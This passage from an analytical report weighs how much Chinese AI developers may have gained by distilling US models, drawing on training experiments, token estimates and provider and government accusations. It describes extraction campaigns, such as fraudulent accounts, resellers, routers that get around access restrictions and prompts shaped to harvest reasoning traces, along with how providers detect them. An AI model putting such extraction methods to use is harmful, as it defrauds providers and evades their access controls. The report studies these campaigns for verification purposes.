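DeepSeek also had the teacher's complete reasoning traces, which foreign customers usually lack. CNAS reports that carefully written prompts can still extract hidden traces, but a student that sees only final answers would probably gain less than the table suggests.

### Small datasets and narrow gains

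*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how few examples distillation needs. The team collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, then cut them to 1,000. They dropped badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and spread the selection over 50 subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Making the model think for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, raised the score to 56.7%. The teacher scored 60.0%, which is one more correct answer on the 30-problem test.

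Training on all 59,000 examples added little. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the small set were correct, so the student seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it learned specific answers. Seven GPU-hours can't have taught it much mathematics, so the examples more likely brought out ability it already had from Alibaba's pre-training. If so, the gains that take the least compute go to developers that already have a strong base model, and the compute used to train that model should appear in someone's declaration.

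The choice of teacher mattered too. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other projects that each trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 examples. The model trained on R1's traces scored 63.3% on AIME, compared with 43.3% for the one trained on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a weaker Alibaba model.

Even before reasoning models, researchers questioned how well imitation generalizes beyond the training examples, as in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested a newer version of the question by training two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement from its own attempts. The table shows averages over four tests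 in each group.

| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After distillation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The distilled copy improved greatly at mathematics but lost more than half its score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Its score on one of these tests fell to 1.7%, perhaps because it had stopped answering in the expected form rather than because it had lost the knowledge. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) repeated the comparison on two smaller Qwen models and again found that the fine-tuned versions sometimes forgot general skills.

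Such forgetting is avoidable. Across many models and sizes, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that training a base model to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic with little loss elsewhere, except in knowledge, especially about culture. The breadth of the data probably explains part of the difference, since Huan and colleagues used only mathematics, while 22% of DeepSeek's examples were general tasks.

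An excess that appears only in mathematics and code is thus easier to attribute to distillation than one that extends to recalling obscure facts. But a narrow excess doesn't prove distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to US ones on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but concedes that developers with limited resources would produce the same pattern by prioritizing the most useful skills.

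### How much text a developer could collect

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting outputs from its Claude models, and attributed over 13 million exchanges to one of them, MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The Olmo 3 team had a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a tenfold increase in such a dataset reasonable. The table uses his two figures for tokens per exchange and adds a lower one.

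| Teacher text per exchange | Total for 13 million exchanges | Multiple of Olmo 3's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 13 billion tokens | 0.65 |
| 10,000 tokens | 130 billion tokens | 6.5 |
| 25,000 tokens | 325 billion tokens | 16 |

The lower figure accounts for the fact that an exchange includes what the customer sends as well as what the teacher writes. MiniMax's alleged target was agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps. Each request typically repeats the relevant files and the earlier steps, so an exchange of 10,000 tokens may contain only 1,000 tokens of new teacher text. Filtering would reduce the usable amount further, while accounts that Anthropic missed and any use of other companies' models would increase it.

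CNAS argues that the text collected from Claude, even divided among the three companies, exceeded R1's whole fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal third of Lambert's total of 150 to 400 billion tokens would be about one order of magnitude larger than that dataset, or roughly 8 to 31 times its size, given estimates of the dataset that range from 4.3 billion tokens (DeepSeek's paper) to 6.4 billion (CNAS). The division was also very unequal. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's alleged share would be 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, less than the company had generated for R1, and he expects it to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models.

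Even the largest of these volumes needs little compute from the student's developer. Training a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters on 325 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3's pre-training compute. Generating that many tokens with a model of the same size would take less than 1%. So most of the saving must come from access to a teacher that the developer never had to train, and from all the drafts and processing behind each token that is kept, rather than from generating the final text on a foreign company's chips. The drafts and processing can take a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data, comparable to the 2.8 million that V3 took, though on different chips.

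### The case for a several-fold saving

Epoch AI makes the most explicit estimate. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The results for models distilled from R1 would support a larger saving on mathematics alone, so Epoch AI looked for cases that cover many skills.

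Epoch AI's first case is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training pipeline, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The second case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. With the same number of training tokens, a model with a third of the parameters takes a third of the compute to train.

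Both cases tend to overstate how much compute foreign distillation can save. OpenAI can give its small models the teacher's full probabilities and hidden reasoning. Voters comparing two chat answers may not notice weaknesses that harder tests expose, and Epoch AI says the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. For broad skills, this evidence suggests that distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of two to six, with the lower half of that range more likely for a developer that depends on an API. The central estimate for Kimi K2.5 falls within that range, so an excess of that size doesn't rule out distillation. A broad excess of ten times or more would be hard to explain by distillation alone.

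### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Distillation matters less if most of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In that case, teacher text only provides the first successes for reinforcement learning to build on. A developer that lost access to US models could get those by paying experts to write solutions, or by sampling its own model many times and fine-tuning it on the attempts that worked. The hard parts would still be finding varied problems and reliable ways to check the answers, which a teacher's transcripts don't provide.

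R1-Zero is the best evidence for this view. DeepSeek took V3's base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded the model only for correct answers in the right format. Over 10,400 steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, two points below the finished R1. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours. All the post-training DeepSeek lists for R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is worth $294,000, well below Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning.

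*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web data used to train its base model, V3, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says the company did not deliberately add any during the final phase of pre-training. To check whether its method depended on such answers, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The method therefore works on a model that has seen no output from OpenAI's reasoning models, although this small model scored far below R1-Zero.

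R1-Zero was also much weaker than R1 outside mathematics. It scored 12.2% on a code-editing test, compared with 53.3% for R1, and its competitive programming rating was 1,444, compared with 2,029. DeepSeek closed these gaps with supervised examples and further reinforcement learning. Examples evidently matter most for skills that a program can't easily grade, so those are the skills where a developer can gain the most from somebody else's model.

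CNAS argues that the stages of training reinforce one another. Fine-tuning on better examples lets a model solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, where it then learns more advanced strategies, and its improved outputs can be used to pre-train the next model. The calculation with 16 attempts shows why the first step is plausible. R1's development gives mixed evidence on whether an early advantage lasts. Fine-tuning on a few thousand initial examples lowered the model's AIME score to 59.0%, reinforcement learning brought it back up to 74.0%, and the finished model scored almost the same as R1-Zero. The gains in programming lasted. The cycle also works with domestic teacher models, as when DeepSeek used an intermediate version of R1 to write most of the final version's reasoning examples.

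### Whether distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed

The US official cited by AsiaOne called industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed. Neither side gave a number, but the experiments allow a rough test. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5, the nearest US model with an estimate. Savings from different sources multiply, so it makes sense to divide this factor of 11 on a logarithmic scale. A threefold saving from distillation would account for log 3 / log 11, or 46% of the gap, and a fivefold saving for 67%. Epoch AI's "several-fold" could mean either, so distillation's share could be below or above half. The official could be right about this model, but only if distillation saved close to the most compute that the evidence supports.

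The capability gap may also have narrowed less than the official implies. Epoch AI's weak guess is that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap between the two countries has changed much over time. If so, distillation may have helped Chinese developers keep pace with the frontier rather than catch up to it.

Results from DeepSeek's latest models support the two people who disputed the official and who see distillation as one factor among several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller V4 base model, with 13 billion active parameters, beats the previous base model, with 37 billion, on most tests. The smaller model loses on some mathematics and coding tests, and it was trained on a very large dataset of 32 trillion tokens. Still, fine-tuning on Claude's outputs can't explain the improvement, because the comparison uses the models as they were before any post-training.

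A shortage of chips has also continued to hurt DeepSeek. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and went back to Nvidia's. A Chinese blogger attributed V4's lack of image and audio abilities to limited computing power and cash. DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the frontier. If DeepSeek could have replaced most of its compute with a rival's outputs, it would have had less reason to struggle with the chips.

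CNAS infers that distillation is valuable from companies' use of it, which would be a "remarkable strategic error" in a fierce market if it brought no benefit. This is evidence of some benefit, but it doesn't tell us much about the size. Buying answers costs much less than building a cluster, so a modest improvement would justify the expense. CNAS also points to China's underdeveloped market for expert-written training data as a sign that developers there depend on US models. But they may simply not have needed such a market while a cheaper source was available.

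Interconnects takes a position between these that best fits the experiments. A developer that lacks a training pipeline for some skill can gain a lot by distilling from the best model in that area. The gains are smaller for other skills, and training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse for reasons that researchers struggle to predict. Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag.

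Measuring the savings directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that outsiders have neither the base model's training data nor the distilled text. If the distilled text was used only in post-training, the test would cost much less, since both versions could start from the same base model. R1's post-training cost a few hundred thousand dollars, though post-training newer models probably costs far more. The missing data is the harder problem, and only the developer could supply it.

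### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Students can outperform their teachers, so a model's lead over every available US model doesn't rule out distillation as the cause. Although the formula fitted by Busbridge and colleagues treats the teacher's loss as the lowest a student can reach, some of their students achieved a lower loss. Interconnects attributes much of the lead that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once had over the larger Opus to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

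Filtering the teacher's answers is one way to train a student that outperforms it. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but it solves 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer that samples repeatedly and keeps only the correct solutions therefore trains on better answers than R1 gives on an average attempt. Reinforcement learning after distillation can take the student further, because it rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to the teacher. This training uses the developer's own chips, so if a student is well ahead of its teachers, the developer's domestic compute use should include a substantial reinforcement learning run.

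A student can also combine teachers that are each best at something different. DeepSeek built V4 this way, and its report describes distillation from more than ten teachers into one student. All of them were DeepSeek's own models. The company made specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, giving each one fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merged their abilities with a method called on-policy distillation:

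loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ)

The student writes its own answer, and the loss measures how far its probabilities at each token are from each specialist's, weighted by the specialist's relative importance, wᵢ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions match, and in this form it is large when the student favours tokens to which the specialist gives low probability. Nobody could do this calculation with Claude or GPT through an API. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it covers the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the system loads each teacher's parameters from the company's own storage.

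Other developers use related methods. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar merging of specialists in MiMo-V2-Flash. The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report is therefore not an admission that the developer used a US model. However, V4's method leaves open where the specialists' fine-tuning examples came from. Training the specialists also adds to the domestic compute total. V4's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, and a declaration limited to that run would omit the compute used to train every specialist.

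## Checking access records and published documents for distillation

Distillation could plausibly explain capability that would normally take a few times the declared compute, so the analyst next needs evidence that the developer trained on another company's model outputs. Most of that evidence comes from the US companies whose models were allegedly distilled. They keep records of who used their models, and several have accused Chinese developers by name. Chinese research papers, patents and job advertisements provide a check on these accusations because the accusers didn't write them.

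### What a provider can see

Each request to a commercial model comes with an account, a payment method, a network address and technical details about the software that sent it (request metadata). The provider also processes the prompt and the answer, although it stores neither for some business customers. Investigators also get leads from outside the provider. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* mentions intelligence partners and public sources.

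To accuse a developer of distillation, a provider has to establish that a group of accounts is connected, that the developer controls them, and that their purpose is to collect training data. Every type of record could have an innocent explanation.

| Record | What it can suggest | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | The accounts share an operator | Unrelated customers use the same reseller |
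| Payment details | One buyer pays for many accounts | A reseller pays on behalf of its customers |
| Request metadata | A particular company's employee sent the request | The employee was writing software, not collecting data |
| Timing | Someone is spreading one job over many accounts | A reseller is balancing its traffic |
| Prompts | Someone is building a training set | Benchmark tests or repetitive office work |
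| Volume | The account serves more than one person | A coding agent sends a request at every step |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how investigators can combine different access records. The company linked one set of accounts through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and synchronized timing, then traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It connected another set to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A genuine match with a named employee is much stronger evidence than a shared network address, but Anthropic published no examples that outsiders could check.

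Prompts are the main evidence of a user's purpose. Anthropic describes one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A single request like this looks like ordinary office work, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

Benchmark testing can produce a similar pattern when the number of exchanges is small. Chinese developers regularly compare their models with Claude, and an agent test can take a hundred requests per task. Running Claude three times on 500 such tasks would generate 150,000 exchanges, as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. But testing can't plausibly explain tens of millions of exchanges, and a tester would have little reason to ask Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, as DeepSeek allegedly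 did in some prompts.

Resellers make it harder to identify the customer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so customers there use intermediaries that hide where requests come from. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the buyers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges to model developers. A provider may blame a developer for someone else's requests, or miss a developer that bought its training data from a reseller. Resellers sometimes substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for, so records sold as Claude's answers may contain another model's text.

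### The accusations against DeepSeek in 2025

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models after R1 appeared in January 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

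None of them released the underlying records, and all had an interest in the matter. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Sacks spoke for a government whose chip restrictions would look less effective if DeepSeek had matched o1 unaided. Just Security, which repeats Microsoft's and Sacks's claims, argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies.

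The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in its 2025 report, calling it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026) quoted this finding in testimony to the committee. The word "unlawful" is open to dispute. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, but breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime, and AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal.

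DeepSeek responded in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company denied deliberately using OpenAI's answers in the final phase of V3's pre-training. In the review file published with the paper, its researchers also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

This denial is credible because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so DeepSeek would have had trouble collecting them in bulk, and because R1-Zero learned to reason without any supervised examples. But DeepSeek did not release its training data, so the referees could not check the denial against it. The denial also does not rule out other uses of OpenAI's models, such as grading answers, and it does not cover the models DeepSeek trained later.

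### The disclosures of February 2026

In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models automatically and used third-party routers to get around access restrictions. Google reported that attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities had increased over the preceding year.

Anthropic followed on February 23 with the first detailed numbers. It accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

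- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning on varied tasks, at having Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and at censorship-safe rewording.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, aimed at agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.
- MiniMax had over 13 million, aimed at agentic coding and at the use and coordination of tools.

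MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the total and DeepSeek, though better known, for less than 1%. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic's case depends on whether it grouped the accounts correctly.

The evidence against MiniMax is the strongest of the three because Anthropic observed the traffic before MiniMax released the model in question. Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The sudden redirection of millions of similar requests suggests that one organization wanted the best available teacher model, though a quick switch alone might come from any enthusiastic customer.

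Anthropic sells the product that these companies allegedly copied, and it also campaigns for export controls on chips. In the same statement, it argued that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that people are wrong to treat this progress as proof that the controls don't work. Counts of exchanges cannot support that claim, because they don't measure how much any Chinese model improved. Supporters of export controls also have a reason to prefer distillation to hidden compute as an explanation, because if smuggled chips were responsible, the controls would have failed at their main purpose.

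### The White House memorandum and the letter about Alibaba

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "industrial-scale" distillation on April 23, 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he mostly blamed actors based in China and said distillation let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He promised to share intelligence with US developers and help them build defences. The government's stake was diplomatic as well as economic, because President Trump was due in Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions.

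Anthropic made a much larger accusation in a letter dated June 10 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters saw the letter, and *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports its main figures. Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory allegedly generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, which is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account per day. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, and Alibaba had no comment.

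In the letter, Anthropic presented the campaign as defiance of the Kratsios memorandum. By Anthropic's own dates, the campaign started the day before the memorandum came out, although nearly all the alleged traffic came afterwards. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that the letter was meant to persuade as well as inform. Anthropic used it to ask for penalties on companies that distil without permission, continued chip controls, and clearer antitrust rules so that US developers could share more information.

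Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, said the accusation might make the company look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits. He expected the doubts to have the larger effect. Anthropic's financial interest is therefore a reason to ask for its records, but it doesn't clearly give the company a motive to exaggerate.

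### Anthropic's September counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity up to August 2026 and accuses seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Alleged use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting reasoning traces for fine-tuning; developing training infrastructure |
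| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering Moonshot's own customers and saving some exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering some of DeepSeek's customers and collecting reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning traces, grading outputs and filtering training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its users' sessions to make training examples |

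The other two companies are SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Because the service focused only on Anthropic and OpenAI models, Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest customers' exchanges with them. But a reseller without that aim might make the same choice, since customers in China can get Chinese models without a reseller.

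The new count for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At the letter's average rate, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges would fall between May 1 and June 5. That would leave 128 million for the next 56 days, or 2.3 million a day. This rate is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports, although Anthropic may also have attributed more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent up to about 860 requests each per day, far more than one person would type, though automated coding agents could send that many.

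DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its total in the February disclosure. Lambert's judgement that Claude had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models is therefore out of date, since he based it on the February total. The new total is still a poor measure of training data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved "at least a portion" of its relayed exchanges, so some of this traffic served customers without adding to a training set.

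The counts also depend on separating companies that use the same reseller. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, so it presumably examined individual requests rather than attributing whole pools to one company. Outsiders can't check how well it did this. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusation, calls the February and June counts allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

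### Testing the September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

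The agencies base the word "core" on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how hard a company worked to collect outputs, and is only weak evidence of how much its models depend on them. In attributing campaigns to individual companies, the agencies list models and skills but provide no logs, account counts or sample prompts. They may have good reasons to protect their sources, but readers can test only the lists.

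The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but this list is inconsistent with the models' release dates. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table lists each teacher model's public release date and the versions of DeepSeek's models that it could have helped to train.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release | Earliest plausible DeepSeek student |
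|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Original V3 or the May 2025 update of R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | March 2025 update of V3 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | May 2025 update of R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | May 2025 update of R1 |
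| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

At least nine of the twelve teacher models came out after the original R1. DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for updated models throughout 2025, so later versions could explain this part of the mismatch. They can't explain the agencies' dates, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, and DeepSeek could hardly have distilled them by mid-2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or somebody merged lists from different periods.

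The agencies also appear to mean the original models. They say R1 was released in early 2025, and they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which finished training in 2024. Of the listed teachers, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini could have supplied data for V3. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that R1 rivalled and the most obvious candidate for its teacher.

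MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after M2 came out in October. Again, the actual student could be a later version, such as M2.1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that a developer could use without sending OpenAI any requests, and its licence allows this.

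Anthropic's own account gives little support to the agencies' claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In its September report, Anthropic mentions only one case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. That case appears to be Zhipu's, whose staff tried Fable and then switched to models with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus models. The agencies may know about purchased transcripts or other traffic that Anthropic didn't attribute to Moonshot, but they don't say so.

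Because of these errors, an analyst shouldn't use the advisory to explain the performance of the original V3 or R1, although the errors don't clear the companies. The advisory fits DeepSeek's later versions better, if someone establishes which version each set of outputs was used to train.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Moonshot competes with OpenAI, and its Kimi K3 had been winning US customers. Two US companies and the US government have now accused Moonshot, but these are not three independent findings. The White House promised in April to share intelligence with developers, and Fudan University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against unauthorized distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

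### How Chinese officials replied

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the advisory as unfounded the next day and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports a fuller answer from the Commerce Ministry. The ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence. The ministry and the newspaper both have an obvious interest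 in defending China's technology industry, but the objection is fair when applied to the published lists.

The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard. In July it said that many US companies had used Chinese models for distillation in their research and training. Just Security raises the related complaint that US developers trained their models on text scraped from the internet without permission. These arguments matter for deciding who has behaved fairly, but they aren't a denial of distillation. If distillation is as common as the ministry says, Chinese developers have probably done it too.

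The technical question for a verifier is the same whether or not the foreign developer permitted the distillation. An American company that trains on a Chinese model's outputs is also practising foreign distillation, but leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so their developers have no central record of who used them.

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. AsiaOne reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments. This account comes only from the US side, and neither the US nor the Chinese agency answered requests for comment.

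### What Chinese documents add

The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne is valuable because it relies on academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government records that Chinese organizations produced for their own purposes. Together, these documents describe researchers using US models to answer questions and write code, companies developing software to automate the process, and specialist workers preparing the results for training.

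Some of the papers show more than any provider's logs, because they describe training on the outputs as well as collecting them. Alibaba, one of the accused companies, published the paper on training small Qwen models with GPT-4's answers. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organize such work. Both projects are narrow. Alibaba's shows that the company had the skills and willingness to use American models' outputs, but not that it trained its flagship models the same way.

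The government documents give less support to the US claim of official involvement. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation to make models cheaper and easier to deploy. AsiaOne found no instruction in it to distil American models. A factory can follow the policy by distilling a Chinese model, so the policy alone is poor evidence of a state campaign to extract US capabilities.

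*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank that follows China's security policy. Two of the clearest examples involve older OpenAI models. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used InstructGPT to generate eight answers to each question, corrected the weak ones by hand, and trained their own model on the results. A military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarize computer code, and reported no significant difference in quality between their summaries and GPT-3.5's.

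Cheung estimates that publication takes one to two years, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. He treats this work as the minimum Chinese researchers can do now. But most of his examples come from universities and military institutes building small, specialized models. They are evidence that distillation is widespread in China, though only indirect evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot reached the frontier.

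Some of Cheung's references also need checking. He describes one paper as an effort to avoid detection in distillation attacks, but the work he cites is about backdoors in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model. In that work, distillation helps an attacker hide a tampered model rather than copy a foreign one. Three other footnotes appear to be shuffled. For example, the footnote for a paper on removing watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's outputs) leads to one about classifying text on limited hardware, while a paper on attacking watermarks appears under a different claim. Cheung is also inconsistent about distillation's overall effect, since he calls it "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in his summary but says in his conclusion that its role is "not decisive".

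### From collected outputs to a trained model

Access records are good evidence that a company collected outputs. They normally don't show what the company did with them, because training happens on its own machines. The company might discard the outputs, use them only to test its models, or use them to train an experimental model that it never releases.

A provider can sometimes learn more about a developer's training if the developer also uses the teacher as a programming assistant. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop infrastructure for its own models. Such code and run records could show which data went into which model. They may be the basis for Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Anthropic has not published them. A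 neutral examiner given these records could assess the claim much more easily than from counts of exchanges.

Even proof that a developer used the data would not show how much it helped. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which suggests the data could have helped. Helen Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Anthropic published its larger counts after she testified, and they strengthen the evidence of collection more than they change the estimate of its effect.

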